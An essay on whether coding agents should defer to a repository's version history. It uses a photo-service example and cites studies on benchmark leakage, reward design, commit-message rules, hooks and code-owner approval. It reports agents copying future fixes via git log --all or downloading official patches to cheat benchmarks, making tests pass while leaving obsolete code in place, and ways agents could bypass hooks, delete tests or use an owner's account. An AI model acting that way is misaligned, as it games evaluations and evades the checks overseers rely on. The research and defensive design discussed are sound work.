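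In the run mentioned earlier, a bug report's hint about a regression led an agent to search the log for the old issue. The bug was in how bluemonday compared the names of HTML tags. Bluemonday is a Go library that cleans HTML so that attackers can't insert scripts into a web page. The diff the agent found contained exactly the change needed to fix the new bug. The agent followed it almost line for line and credited "the fix pattern used before" in its closing message. The patch stopped the attack and passed the test that the developers had written for their own fix.

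*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* treats this as leakage, though it calls the agent's query reasonable. It doesn't state explicitly whether the commit was older than the bug, but the hint about a regression and the agent's closing words suggest that it was. The paper also notes that for regressions, an old commit may already contain the answer. If the commit was older, it gave the agent no information from the future. Similarly, in the photo service, an agent that can't see Mara's 2024 revert can still find the missing line and the reason for it in her 2023 commit, which any maintainer would also have.

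A benchmark designer may still want to remove the version history. If the aim is to measure whether a model can work out a fix by itself, a run in which it copied an old one is little evidence either way. Training, however, should teach the model to find the old fix and recognize that it applies again.

Removing only the later commits keeps that possibility open. The builder can do it by copying a single branch that ends at the base commit:

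```
$ git -C photos branch task b27e650
$ git clone --no-local --no-tags --single-branch --branch task photos workspace
$ git -C workspace remote remove origin
```

With the `--no-local` option, the clone contains only Tom's removal and everything before it, and `--all` finds nothing more. Without the option, Git clones a folder on the same machine by copying its whole store of commits, including later ones.

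Neither kind of deletion stops an agent from getting the fix elsewhere. It can download the fix from GitHub if it has a network connection, or it may remember it from its training data. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad et al., 2026) tested three open models in containers without later commits. With the network also cut off, automated judges still found that one model had successfully used remembered code in 33.9% of its runs on SWE-bench-Multilingual. Human reviewers checked a sample of that model's runs without a network and agreed with the judges about success only 70% of the time.

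### Banning commands, or judging intent

A harness can leave the history intact and restrict how the agent uses it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* takes the bluntest approach, banning `git log` and `git show`. The ban is a defensible way to keep a test score clean, though it misses `git blame` and `git diff`, which can also reveal a later commit. It would be a poor training signal because it would penalize an agent equally for reading Mara's explanation from 2023 and for copying her revert from 2024.

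Telling these two apart means looking at what the agent found. Kim and colleagues do this in two stages. Simple rules first flag any run with a suspicious Git command, download or edit to a test. A panel of language models then reads the evidence, with instructions that most flagged runs are innocent. For history lookups, the instructions give the panel several signs to go by, roughly in this order of trust:

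- The commit's date is earlier than the date of the base commit.
- The agent asked for a file as it stood before some commit, in the form `git show <commit>^:<path>`. People do this to recover code from before a regression.
- The commit also appears in a plain `git log`, without `--all`.
- The commit message cites a lower issue number than the task's own. The panel may rely on this only if both numbers clearly come from the same series.

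Each of these shows that the agent was looking at past history, which is allowed. A diff that removes lines that the official fix restores, as Tom's commit would, shows the same thing. The clearest sign of a leak is a commit that came after the base, cites the same issue as the task and touches the same files as the official fix. The panel counts the lookup as copying only if the agent's patch also reflects what the agent saw.

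The warning about issue numbers applies to the paper's own worked example, a task from the web framework Django. The task's number, 14122, is a GitHub pull request number. Early in the run the agent opened a commit labeled "Refs #14357". Django's commit messages cite tickets from a separate tracker, so the label doesn't refer to a later pull request, though it looks like it does. The commit was an ordinary ancestor of the base, and the panel was right to let it pass. The agent cheated thirteen steps later, when it downloaded the official patch from GitHub.

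It would be better to put the plain log at the top of the list. By default, Git prints the date the author wrote a change, so a fix written before the base commit but merged after it would look old. The command `git merge-base --is-ancestor` checks exactly whether one commit is an ancestor of another, and a harness could run it on every commit an agent opens without using a language model.

The first-stage rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and only 31 turned out to be cheating. Kim and colleagues write that most flags for history lookups came from ordinary searches for the cause of a regression. The 31 runs are 1.2% of the whole, but elsewhere the paper gives the confirmed share as 2.5% and as 3.07%. It also reports that no attempt at cheating succeeded, but labels the Django run a confirmed effective case. The distinction between past and future lookups doesn't depend on these totals, but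 given them, a panel of models seems better suited to auditing runs than to deciding each reward.

Ludwig and colleagues make the same distinction. Their judges allow an agent to inspect the base commit and its ancestors, but count `git log --all` as an attempt to cheat. By that standard, an agent that followed the prompt written by Gupta and colleagues would be attempting to cheat. The agents found no later commits because the containers held none, but under an ordinary prompt they looked for them in 18.2% to 60.9% of runs, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they had a network connection.

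The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to write an original solution and not to use Git to reach anything "outside of the current branch". The share of runs in which the agent searched for later commits fell to between 0.9% and 6.7%. With the network off, the instruction barely reduced performance, as the change in pass@1 ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 4.7.

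However, a cautious model could easily read the instruction as ruling out old commit messages too. Its ban on Git commands covers only other branches, but it also requires the agent to base its solution "only on the current repository state" and says any solution will be discarded if the agent has looked for hints. The judges counted attempts to see future repository states but not ordinary history lookups, so the published rates can't show whether those lookups also became less common.

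### What a wiped history may teach

During training, an agent learns to do what its environment rewards. If every training project has exactly one commit, reading the log never raises the reward, and a penalty on length can slightly reduce it. Kim and colleagues applied such a penalty from the third of five rounds. A successful run of *n* tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) received a reward of 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) once *n* exceeded an allowance of *N*, where α sets the size of the penalty. The count included the agent's own reasoning and commands but not the output it read. Under such a rule, the tokens an agent writes in deciding to read the log and requesting it count towards the penalty, however long the log is. Training will tend to remove this behavior if it never raises the reward.

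The same project shows how quickly an agent can lose a habit. In the second round, 41.48% of the agent's tool-use steps contained more than one tool call. That figure fell to 0.16% in the third round and had risen only to 1.79% by the fifth. The researchers hadn't set out to discourage the habit. The drop coincided with the new penalty on length, but they don't establish that the penalty caused it. They later restored some of the habit by training on runs that still showed it, which lowered the benchmark score by about two points.

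Agents trained in projects with no history, or in environments that penalize `git log`, could therefore plausibly stop checking the history. But this is an inference from a different habit in one small model. An agent might learn something narrower, such as not to bother when a project has only one commit. Models are also exposed to a lot of ordinary developer behavior before this stage of training. And the agents that Ludwig and colleagues tested were willing to search through commits, whatever their training had rewarded.

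That willingness may point to the opposite risk. An agent trained in containers whose history contains the fix gets rewarded for running `git log --all` and copying it, so it learns to treat the history as an answer key. That habit is useless in a live project, where nobody has written the fix yet, and it is different from asking why a line exists.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the version history intact and one with it wiped, and then give both copies unfamiliar projects with full histories. Researchers would count how often each copy checked the history of code before editing it, and how often its edits broke something explained in the history. A simpler test may soon be possible, because Ludwig and colleagues plan to publish the full logs of their runs. Anyone could count the `log` and `blame` commands that stayed on the current branch, with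 and without the instruction.

### A task that rewards looking

To train agents to consult version control history, an environment needs a history they can read, no later commits that reveal the answer, and a score that depends on something the history explains. The repair tests by Jiang and colleagues meet the first two requirements. They rebuilt each project's history so that it ended at the faulty version, and let agents query it with `git log`, `git show`, `git diff` and `git blame`. The tasks that Kim and colleagues used for training suggest another way to keep the answer out of the history. A model generates a change to a real project, along with the reference patch and the hidden tests, so the project's developers never committed that fix.

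The photo service could supply such a task. The builder keeps the history up to the present, including Tom's removal and Mara's revert, and asks the agent to make the upload tests run faster. On the fast disk of a test machine, the visible tests pass with or without the delay. The score comes from this rule:

```
reward 1 if
    the visible tests pass, and
    the upload tests run faster than before, and
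    the index records the right size when a flush takes 150 ms
otherwise 0
```

An agent that deletes the delay fails the third condition, and one that leaves the file alone fails the second. An agent meets all three if it reads Mara's message, finds the flush thread and waits for it to finish, instead of waiting a fixed 200 milliseconds. The rule gives no reward for running `git log`, because that would lead agents to run it as a ritual again. The rule protects only the behavior that the old line was meant to secure, so an agent can change the line itself.

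The builder would have to check that the history helps. A careful agent might discover the flush thread by reading the code for `close()`. The builder could run each task with and without the history and keep only the tasks that agents pass more often with it. This would remove tasks that agents can solve from the code alone.

Getting the training started is also a problem. Kim and colleagues run eight attempts at each task and score each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of the eight look up the delay and pass, they score about 1.7 and the other six about -0.6, so the update favors what the two did. If none of the eight looks, they all fail with identical rewards, and the training discards the group.

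Hints in the task description can get around this. In one of the paper's examples, rewording the description while keeping the code and tests the same raised the model's success rate from 0% to 50% and then to 100%. A builder could start with a report that mentions an earlier fix, as the bluemonday report did, and remove the mention once agents start looking for earlier fixes without it.

The training set would also need other kinds of tasks, because if old lines always mattered, the agent would learn never to delete anything. In some tasks, the reason for the old line should no longer apply, as when the flush thread is gone and the delay only wastes time. In others, the commit message should be wrong, perhaps with a claim that `close()` now waits for the disk when the code shows that it doesn't. Many should have a long history with nothing relevant in it, so that the agent also learns when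 not to search past commits.

Hidden tests are the hardest part to supply. Some can come from the tests that developers add along with a fix, which catch many faulty patches. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the reported failure in 90.2% of cases, but about a third of those patches failed the developers' own test. When no test covers a strange line, somebody has to write one from the commit message, and some reasons for a line are very hard to test, as the Debian fault showed. This kind of training can reward agents only for preserving behavior that has a test, and the hope is that the habit carries over to untested behavior.

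## The case for prohibitions that the repository states and enforces

A project that has a test for the behavior an old line of code protects can use it to reward agents in training. It can also run the test on every change and reject those that fail, whether they come from a well-trained agent, a careless one or Tom. This third position depends less on agents reading history well. If a change must not happen, the repository should state that in a form a program can find and, where possible, reject the change automatically.

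A log is a weak way to forbid anything. Mara's revert records that she put the delay back, and the reader has to infer that nobody should take it out again. Sometimes that inference is wrong, because people also revert good changes to get a release out on time, for instance, and restore them a week later. Stating the prohibition removes the need to infer it, and enforcing it means the outcome no longer depends on what the agent read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) concludes that a one-page rules file worked only as advice to coding agents, while a gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests they sent through it.

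### The forms a prohibition can take

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) defines a norm as *n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*), where *r* is the required behavior, *s* the files it covers, *c* the condition under which it applies and *e* any exception. For the delay, *r* is that `finish_upload` must not register a file before the flush finishes, and *s* is `uploads.py`. The condition *c* is that a background thread does the flushing, and the exception *e* allows anyone to remove the delay if the function waits for that thread in another way. A rule like "never touch the sleep" leaves out the condition and the exception, so it would also forbid the best repair.

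A project can put such a rule in several places. The table lists them roughly from the easiest to bypass to the hardest, for an agent that can edit files, run commands in its own clone and push branches, but cannot administer the repository.

| Form | When it has an effect | What the agent could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Revert in the log | When someone finds it and draws the right inference | Make the undone change again |
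| Code comment | When someone reads that part of the file | Delete it in the same edit |
| Structured commit message | When someone queries the log | Ignore it, or lose it by squashing or rewriting a branch |
| Context file | At the start of each session | Edit the file |
| Executable check | Whenever the check runs | Edit or delete the check |
| Local commit hook | At each commit, in clones that have the hook | Skip the hook or edit it |
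| Required owner approval | Before a merge | Nothing, unless it can approve as an owner or change the ownership rules |
| Protected branch | At every push or merge to that branch | Nothing, unless it obtains an administrator's rights |

The order would be different if it ranked the forms by how likely an agent is to notice them. A comment is easy to delete, but anyone who opens the function sees it, and its deletion shows up in the diff for a reviewer. One line above the delay would probably have stopped Tom:

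```python
    # Wait for the flush thread, or the index records size 0 (8c41d7e).
    time.sleep(0.2)
```

The agent reads a context file even sooner, before it opens any code. But the file is better suited to rules that apply across the project, such as a ban on editing generated files. A large project may have hundreds of odd lines like the delay, and explaining them all there would take up much of every session, even those spent on the settings page.

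### Lore: rules in commit messages

Commit messages can hold those hundreds of explanations because an agent only has to read the ones for the file it is working on. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes turning commit messages into searchable records of decisions. Its example is a login component that treats every error in the 400 range as an expired session. An agent might narrow this to the one correct code because the broad handling looks sloppy. The commit message explains that the login service returns inconsistent codes, and a trailer warns later developers not to narrow the handling without checking how that service behaves.

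Lore defines nine trailers, and three of them can act as rules. `Constraint` records a limit that shaped the decision and may still hold. `Rejected` names an alternative and the reason the author dismissed it. `Directive` is an instruction to whoever modifies the code next. `Tested` and `Not-tested` record what the author checked and what they didn't. `Confidence`, `Scope-risk` and `Reversibility` grade the change, and `Related` points to other commits. All of them are optional, and teams can add their own.

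`Rejected` may be the most useful for agents, because a diff never contains the options the author turned down. In the login example, somebody considered making sessions last 24 hours, which would have broken a security policy. An agent that saw only the code might well propose the same thing.

Mara can't add trailers to her 2023 commit without changing its identifier and that of every commit after it. She needs a new commit, and it has to touch `uploads.py`, since a log limited to that file leaves out commits that don't. Adding the comment above gives her the occasion:

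```
Explain the delay in finish_upload

close() returns before the flush thread has finished.

Constraint: The index must not read a file before its flush ends
Rejected: Remove the delay (b27e650) | zero-size files came back
Directive: Do not remove or shorten the delay unless finish_upload
  waits for the flush thread in another way
Not-tested: Disks that need more than 200 ms
Related: 8c41d7e
```

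If this commit is `c7719ae`, an agent can get the rule with a single query:

```
$ git log --grep='^Directive:' \
    --format='%h%n%(trailers:key=Directive)' -- uploads.py
c7719ae
Directive: Do not remove or shorten the delay unless finish_upload
  waits for the flush thread in another way
```

`git log` has no `--trailer=` filter, although Stetsenko gives it as the standard way to search. The query above instead combines a text search from a Lore add-on for Claude Code on GitHub with a format option from *Using git notes for AI context* that prints only chosen trailers. Git reads trailers only from the last paragraph of a message, so a blank line before `Not-tested` would stop the format option from printing the three trailers above it, though the text search would still find them.

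In Lore's intended workflow, an agent runs `lore context <path>` before modifying a file to get the decision history for that path. Any agent that can run shell commands can do this. It is still a history check, but with a better record to read. Nothing in the protocol enforces it, so an agent that skips the command can delete the delay without seeing the directive.

Stetsenko acknowledges that writing these records by hand would be tedious, but argues that an agent that has just made a change already has the reasons in its context, so people only need to review what it writes. Stetsenko admits that reviewers may approve poor records and suggests a `lore validate` command as a safeguard. A validator can check a record's format, but not whether its reasons are true. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* that ordinary commit messages are often poor or inconsistent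 with their diffs. Adding a label like `Constraint` to such a message doesn't make its claims more accurate. Anyone who can commit can write a directive, and Stetsenko concedes that Lore "does not solve the trust problem; it makes trust auditable".

The paper proposes a six-month trial but reports no experiment. In the trial, two teams would work on the same project, one with Lore and the other with conventional commit messages. It would compare how often agents complete their tasks, how long they take to reach a correct solution, how often they propose previously rejected approaches, and how many rounds of review each change needs. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, and with only two teams it would be hard to separate the effect of Lore from other differences between the teams. Assigning tasks at random within one team would be more informative. Uptake also looks small. skills.sh's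 *Lore Setup* (2026), the listing for a companion to the Claude Code add-on, shows 60 installations.

The closest thing to a test comes from CommitLore, a separate tool that stores similar records in Git and shows them to the agent before an edit. Its documentation, *CommitLore*, reports that agents proposed a ruled-out approach again in 16 of 580 cases (2.8%) with the records and in 109 of 579 (18.8%) without them. This is encouraging for Lore's central claim, but the tool's developers ran the test themselves, with one model and invented tasks. CommitLore also delivered the records automatically, whereas Lore leaves the agent to fetch them, so Lore's effect would probably be smaller.

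The same documentation gives a reason not to use such records directly to block edits. CommitLore has an experimental guard that compares an agent's proposal with the approaches ruled out for a path. On a set of 417 decisions, only 44.8% of its alarms were correct, and it found only 22.0% of the proposals it should have flagged. The guard therefore only advises. Comparing prose with prose is too unreliable for blocking edits, so somebody has to turn the rule into code.

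### From written rules to executable checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates that step for context files. It first splits a file such as AGENTS.md into separate rules, keeping the headings above each one. A language model then uses the headings to make each rule's scope clear. For example, it rewrites "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" to say that the rule applies only to backend tests. A model then sorts the rules by type, and a coding agent writes a short Python program for each rule that code can check. Developers can read, edit or disable these programs before they take effect.

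The method of enforcement depends on the type of rule. Sharma illustrates it with the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor:

- **Process rules** govern commands. The file forbids `npm run compile`, so ContextCov puts a small wrapper named `npm` where the shell will find it before the real program. The wrapper refuses the forbidden command, prints the rule and passes other commands on.
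- **Source rules** govern how code looks. A parser turns each file into a tree of its grammatical parts, and the check searches the tree for a banned pattern, such as needless parentheses around a single parameter.
- **Architecture rules** govern how parts of a project fit together. ContextCov draws a graph of which modules import which and looks for forbidden links or misplaced files. Some of these rules depend on intent, such as one against using another component's storage keys. For those, a language model judges the change and can only issue a warning.

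ContextCov interprets vague rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm is better than a missed violation because the false alarm prompts someone to write a clearer rule.

Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. One group of runs had only the written instructions. In the second group, another model criticized each patch against the instructions for up to five rounds, and in the third, ContextCov's checks provided the feedback, with the same limit. The final patch broke no rules in 88.3% of the ContextCov runs, 67.0% of the runs with instructions alone, and 50.3% of the runs with the critic.

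These figures overstate the advantage, because violations were counted using ContextCov's own checks. Its agents could keep correcting their work until those checks passed, while the other agents never saw them. The checks also made mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with 82.81% of the 384 reported violations they examined in the projects' existing code, so about one in six was false. The comparison does show that agents can usually satisfy a precise check once it reports what is wrong. The violations left in the ContextCov runs all concerned source rules, and none concerned process or architecture.

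The number of bugs fixed is a more independent result because it is measured by the benchmark's own tests. Agents with ContextCov solved 172 tasks, and agents with instructions alone solved 159. Only one group solved each of 31 tasks, 22 by the ContextCov group and nine by the other (p = 0.031). Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for them, and the difference would not be significant after the usual correction. The results still suggest that strict checks did no obvious harm to the agents' ability to fix bugs, though they increased the mean run time from 328 seconds to 422.

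The experiment tests ordinary conventions more than prohibitions that arose from a project's history. None of the test projects had an instruction file suited to the experiment, so a model wrote one for each from contributor guides, linter settings and build files. Maintainers had therefore already written down many of the rules. Nobody has shown that ContextCov can protect a line like the delay, whose reason appears only in a commit message.

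If Mara put her directive in AGENTS.md, the easiest check for a model to write would be one that looks for `time.sleep(0.2)` inside `finish_upload`. That would stop Tom, but it would also stop an agent that replaced the delay with a proper wait for the flush thread. She would do better to test for the result she wants:

```python
def test_size_is_right_on_a_slow_disk(tmp_path):
    with slow_disk(seconds=0.15):
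        job = upload(tmp_path / "a.jpg", size=1000)
        finish_upload(job)
    assert index.size(job.path) == 1000, "see commit c7719ae"
```

The helper `slow_disk` makes each flush take 150 milliseconds, as in the training task. If somebody deletes the delay that the test protects, the test fails with an error message that points to the commit explaining the delay. The test would still pass if an agent cut the delay to 160 milliseconds, which may be too short for the slowest disk in use. Slowing the flush to 190 milliseconds would catch more such cuts, but the test might then fail at random on a busy machine.

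A test in the repository is also a file that an agent can delete. The agent in this example was told to speed up the upload tests, and it might decide that a test with a deliberately slow disk is the obvious one to delete.

### Hooks, owners and protected branches

To prevent that, the project has to put the decision somewhere the agent can't edit. Hooks partly achieve this. A hook is a script that another program runs at a fixed point in its work, and the script can usually stop the program's next step.

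Git can run hooks on the developer's machine before it records a commit. One of them, `commit-msg`, can inspect a commit's message and refuse the commit, according to the copy of Git's documentation at repo.or.cz, so a project could use it to require certain trailers. Git doesn't track these hooks, so a new clone doesn't include them, and an agent can skip the main ones with `git commit --no-verify`. They work well for catching forgotten steps, but they are poor protection against an agent that will bypass them to finish its task.

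Agent harnesses have their own hooks, and one could block edits until the agent has checked the history. *YUL* (2026) points out that the model doesn't choose whether such a hook runs. But the agent may be able to change the hook's settings if they are in the working copy, and the hook doesn't restrict agents or people who use other software. *ZORO* (2026) describes a milder control that works with several agents. It revises the agent's plan so that each step cites the rules that apply to it.

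*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records how both kinds of hook performed over six weeks in one person's repository of notes and scripts. A hook on the agents' shell commands blocked all four attempted force-pushes (pushes that overwrite the history on the server) and 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders. It also blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and it missed `git reset --hard` when another option came between `git` and `reset`. A check before each commit did better on a narrower job. In three runs without it, agents added a new file and left the file counts in other documents out of date. In three runs with it, one agent declined the task for an unrelated reason, and the other two corrected the counts after the check refused their first commit.

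A hook on the server is much harder to avoid. Git runs the `pre-receive` hook on the machine that receives a push, before it updates any branch, and rejects the push if the script reports an error. An agent that can only push has no way to edit or skip it. With such a hook, a project could even give Lore's directives some force:

```
for each function that the push changes:
    collect the Directive trailers from its git log -L history
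    leave out any that an approved later commit has cancelled
    if one remains, and no commit in the push cites it and
    gives a reason for the change:
        reject the push, and print the directive
```

This would show Mara's directive, when it mattered, to an agent that had never looked at the log. But it wouldn't evaluate the agent's answer. Agents would also learn of the directive only after doing the work, and a frequently changed function might accumulate so many directives that agents answered each one with a stock phrase.

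A person can judge the answer. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS matches parts of a project with the people responsible for them, and GitHub asks those people to review any pull request that touches their files. By itself this is only a request. As GitHub's *About code owners* explains, an administrator has to switch on required reviews and can then demand an owner's approval before a merge. The photo service might use these rules:

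```
*                        @photo-team
/uploads.py              @mara
/tests/test_uploads.py   @mara
/.github/                @photo-admins
```

According to GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017), the last pattern that matches a file determines its owner. If somebody later added `*.py @tom` at the bottom, Tom would replace Mara as the owner of both her files, with no warning that her rule had stopped working.

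The line for `.github/` protects the rules themselves, assuming that folder contains CODEOWNERS and the scripts that run the tests. GitHub applies the version of CODEOWNERS on the branch that would receive the changes, so an agent can't remove both Mara's rule and the delay in one pull request. Without the `.github/` line, the agent could remove the rule in one pull request, if a member of the team approved it, and then the delay in a second. Docs Like Code's *Protecting a Branch so Only the Docs Team Merges and Publishes* points to a Microsoft documentation project that also gives its CODEOWNERS file an owner.

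All of this depends on branch protection, which can refuse direct pushes, force-pushes and merges whose required tests have failed. Without it, an agent with write access could push straight to the main branch, and nobody would ask Mara. An administrator can turn the protection off, so agents shouldn't run under an administrator's account. They shouldn't have Mara's credentials either, because GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests but can't detect an agent using her account to approve its own work.

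### What each version would stop

The trailer, the test and the approval rule cover different mistakes involving the delay. The table applies when the main branch is protected and GitHub runs the test before each merge.

| What the agent does | Trailer | Test | Mara's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the delay without reading the log | No effect | Blocks the merge | Merge waits for Mara |
| Deletes the delay and the test | No effect unless the agent looks it up | No effect | Merge waits for Mara |
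| Cuts the delay to 160 ms | No effect unless the agent looks it up | Passes | Merge waits for Mara |
| Waits for the flush thread instead | Allows it | Passes | Merge waits for Mara |
| Adds a retry to `start_upload` | Doesn't apply | Passes | Merge waits for Mara |

Mara's approval is the only one of the three that covers every harmful change, but it also holds up harmless ones. CODEOWNERS works on whole files, so she has to approve every edit to `uploads.py`. If nineteen out of twenty requests have nothing to do with the delay, she may start approving them without much thought. Moving `finish_upload` to its own file would reduce the unrelated requests. Even a careful owner can be wrong, as in the Debian case, where an OpenSSL developer favored removing both lines.

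The test gives the most protection against this fault for the effort, since it runs without anyone's attention and still allows the good repair. The project also needs the approval rule to keep agents from deleting the test, and the trailer so that Mara's successor can find out what the test is for. When the reason for a prohibition is one that no test can capture, such as a clause in a customer's contract, the project can rely only on the written record and the owner.

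### How a prohibition should end

Suppose the photo service moves to a storage library whose `close()` waits until the data is on disk. The delay now only wastes time, but Mara's directive is still in the log, and an obedient agent may keep the delay for years. Stetsenko considers it a strength of Lore that a commit and its message can't get out of sync, but the current code can change until it no longer matches either. Lore has a command, `lore stale`, that brings up constraints that may be out of date. A program can easily pick out constraints that are old or whose files have changed a lot since, but someone has to read the code to find out whether a flush thread still exists.

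Context files keep growing when nobody does this. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the history of these files in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over its lifetime. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in rewrites that removed at least 75% of the file, and the files then began to grow again.

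Chakrabarti argues that this happens because maintainers forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to remove it. Testing the file without the instruction may not show whether it is needed, because two instructions can cover the same need, so that removing either one seems safe but removing both causes a failure. To be sure, a maintainer would have to test every combination, which takes 2ⁿ trials for *n* instructions, or about 550 billion for the median file's 39. A maintainer who knows the reason for an instruction only has to check whether that reason still applies.

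Only 0.9% of the instructions came with a recorded reason. In an experiment on short writing tasks, Chakrabarti had a model maintain a list of instructions for another model over 51 rounds. When the maintainer could attach a note explaining each instruction, the list ended up 1.4% longer than a reference list. Without notes, it was 211.3% longer and met no more of the hidden requirements. The tasks were far simpler than running a software project, but the result supports writing down why each prohibition exists, mainly so that somebody can later remove it.

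The reason for a prohibition also determines what should end it. Some rules exist because an agent once made a mistake, and a better model may no longer make it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without the fixes that had followed them. With a current model, four of the tasks ran to completion, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without its fix. Three runs per condition are too few to prove that the fixes are obsolete. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and setting a date to test it again. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The delay is different because it depends on the speed of a thread in the storage code, which a better model doesn't change.

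A prohibition can also be too broad from the start. Cheng (2026), in *From Experiments to Decisions*, studied agents that spent weeks shrinking small programs for a competition and left notes for one another. In one report, an agent ruled out adding a stored constant to a certain kind of program because scaling a result could not change which outputs were positive. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the competition's evaluator rounded its numbers, so a small enough positive result became zero. A later program that used such a constant reached the target, though it also differed from the earlier attempts in other ways, so the constant may not fully explain its success. Cheng suggests recording what was tested and what would justify reopening the question. Mara's `Rejected` line records what was tested by citing the commit that removed the delay outright, and the exception in her directive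 states what would justify reopening the question.

Since nobody can edit the old message in place, a project has to end a prohibition by adding something. The natural place is the commit that finally removes the delay, which could carry a trailer like this:

```
Supersedes: c7719ae | close() now waits for the disk
```

Tools have to support such a trailer, because a plain search for directives still returns the old one. CommitLore tracks which decisions have been replaced and shows agents only those still in force. Git can also attach a note to an old commit without changing its identifier, but an ordinary clone doesn't fetch notes, so agents in fresh clones wouldn't see the cancellation.

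A prohibition can also state when it ends. A later copy of the tool's documentation, Glama's *CommitLore*, describes an `Expires:` line that takes either a date or a condition. A date suits a workaround for a contract that ends in June. For the delay, a date would lift the prohibition while the thread was still running, so the date should only prompt somebody to review the prohibition. A condition such as "when close() waits for the disk" is closer to the reason for the prohibition, but somebody still has to notice when it is met.

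A directive does little to restrain an agent that can cancel it in the same push that violates it. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, agents could add records freely but needed the owner's explicit approval to change a rule. The photo service could follow the same policy by requiring Mara's approval for any commit with a `Supersedes` trailer. Her approval rule already covers such commits to `uploads.py`.

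Her test needs much less upkeep because it forbids a wrong file size without specifying how the code must avoid one. With the new storage library, it passes with or without the delay. An agent that wants to speed up the uploads can then delete the delay, run the test on the slow disk and show Mara that the sizes are still right.

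## The case against deferring to history

The delay in `uploads.py` supports deferring to history, because a person added it after finding a real fault and wrote down why. The newest commit to the same file, "Retry start_upload after a timeout", may not fix a real fault. Suppose a developer asked an agent to make uploads more reliable, and the agent added five retries with growing pauses between them. If no upload had ever timed out, anyone who later looked for the incident behind the retries wouldn't find one.

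Skeptics think more and more code is like the retries. They would rather have agents judge a line by the current code and its tests, and they worry that agents that look for reasons will keep even more code than they do now.

### Code that nobody thought about

The October 2025 essay *Chesterton's Fence is no more* describes a call to Redis, a data store, inside a function that tries up to five times and doubles the wait after each failure. A language model had over-engineered a simple call, but the author, who used to assume that colleagues wrote sensible code, would once have guessed that the retries were added after a bug or an incident. The fence principle assumes that strange code has a purpose because people rarely take the trouble to write it for nothing. A model can write ten extra lines with almost no effort, so their presence is weaker evidence of a purpose.

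History may be a weaker safety signal for AI-generated code, which now makes up a lot of new code. Google has said that as much as 75% of its new code is AI-generated, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*. But code written by an agent may still serve a purpose. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, reverted each block of changed lines separately, and counted the block as needed if the task's tests then failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's.

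By that measure, agents' code is about as purposeful as people's, but the result depends on the measure. When Goel and colleagues also compared behavior with the developer's patch, agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 behind. The second check favors developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. Both checks leave out failed patches, and every task came with a specific request. An agent given a vague request, such as "make uploads more reliable," has more room to add things nobody asked for.

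The essay's remedy goes too far in assuming that any behavior without a test is unnecessary and that anyone may remove it. Judging by the task tests alone, someone could have reverted 33% of the developers' code blocks, taken one at a time. Among the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or swallowing an exception on inputs close to the tested ones. Removing the retries would likewise make no difference until a connection failed. The rule would also have allowed the Debian patch, whose fault an ordinary test was unlikely to catch.

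Checking the history makes it possible to apply the essay's insight more selectively. If the log shows that an agent added the retries last week and the message mentions no incident, the presumption in favor of the retries weakens, but the presumption in favor of Mara's delay does not. To measure how much the presumption has weakened in general, researchers could sample odd-looking lines written by people and by agents, remove each one in a test copy, and ask maintainers whether they care about any resulting change in behavior.

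### Agents that keep too much

*Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* argues that agents already follow the fence principle and that doing so causes problems. Asked to replace a feature that the developer added yesterday, an agent adds a "legacy" fallback to keep the old version working. In the next session, the agent has no memory of how the fallback got there, so it treats the fallback as essential and works around it. After enough rounds, the code is full of restrictions that never mattered, and separating them from the ones that do is an enormous job. The essay suggests that big organizations probably have the same problem, but that people could never create it this fast.

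*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' patches for SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own. In 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests, the model had kept logic that the developer removed and put a condition or a bypass around it. Most often, the new condition handled the reported case and the old logic still ran for everything else. When the researchers added a check for leftover code to 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. The paper acknowledges that some of those patches may be valid repairs that keep the old code.

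In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into newer versions where it broke tests, and asked seven models to clean up. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got every test passing in 23% of the 200 tasks. On 40 of the tasks, the researchers also asked three of the models only to repair the software, without mentioning cleanup. The share of obsolete lines that the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, but the share of broken tests they repaired changed much less, because they found ways to make tests pass while leaving the old code in place.

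Checking the history could make an agent that is already inclined to keep code even more reluctant to remove it. Developers usually explain in commit messages why they added a line, but seldom when it would be safe to remove. Such an agent can read "fall back to v1" as a requirement and cite the commit as a reason to keep the line.

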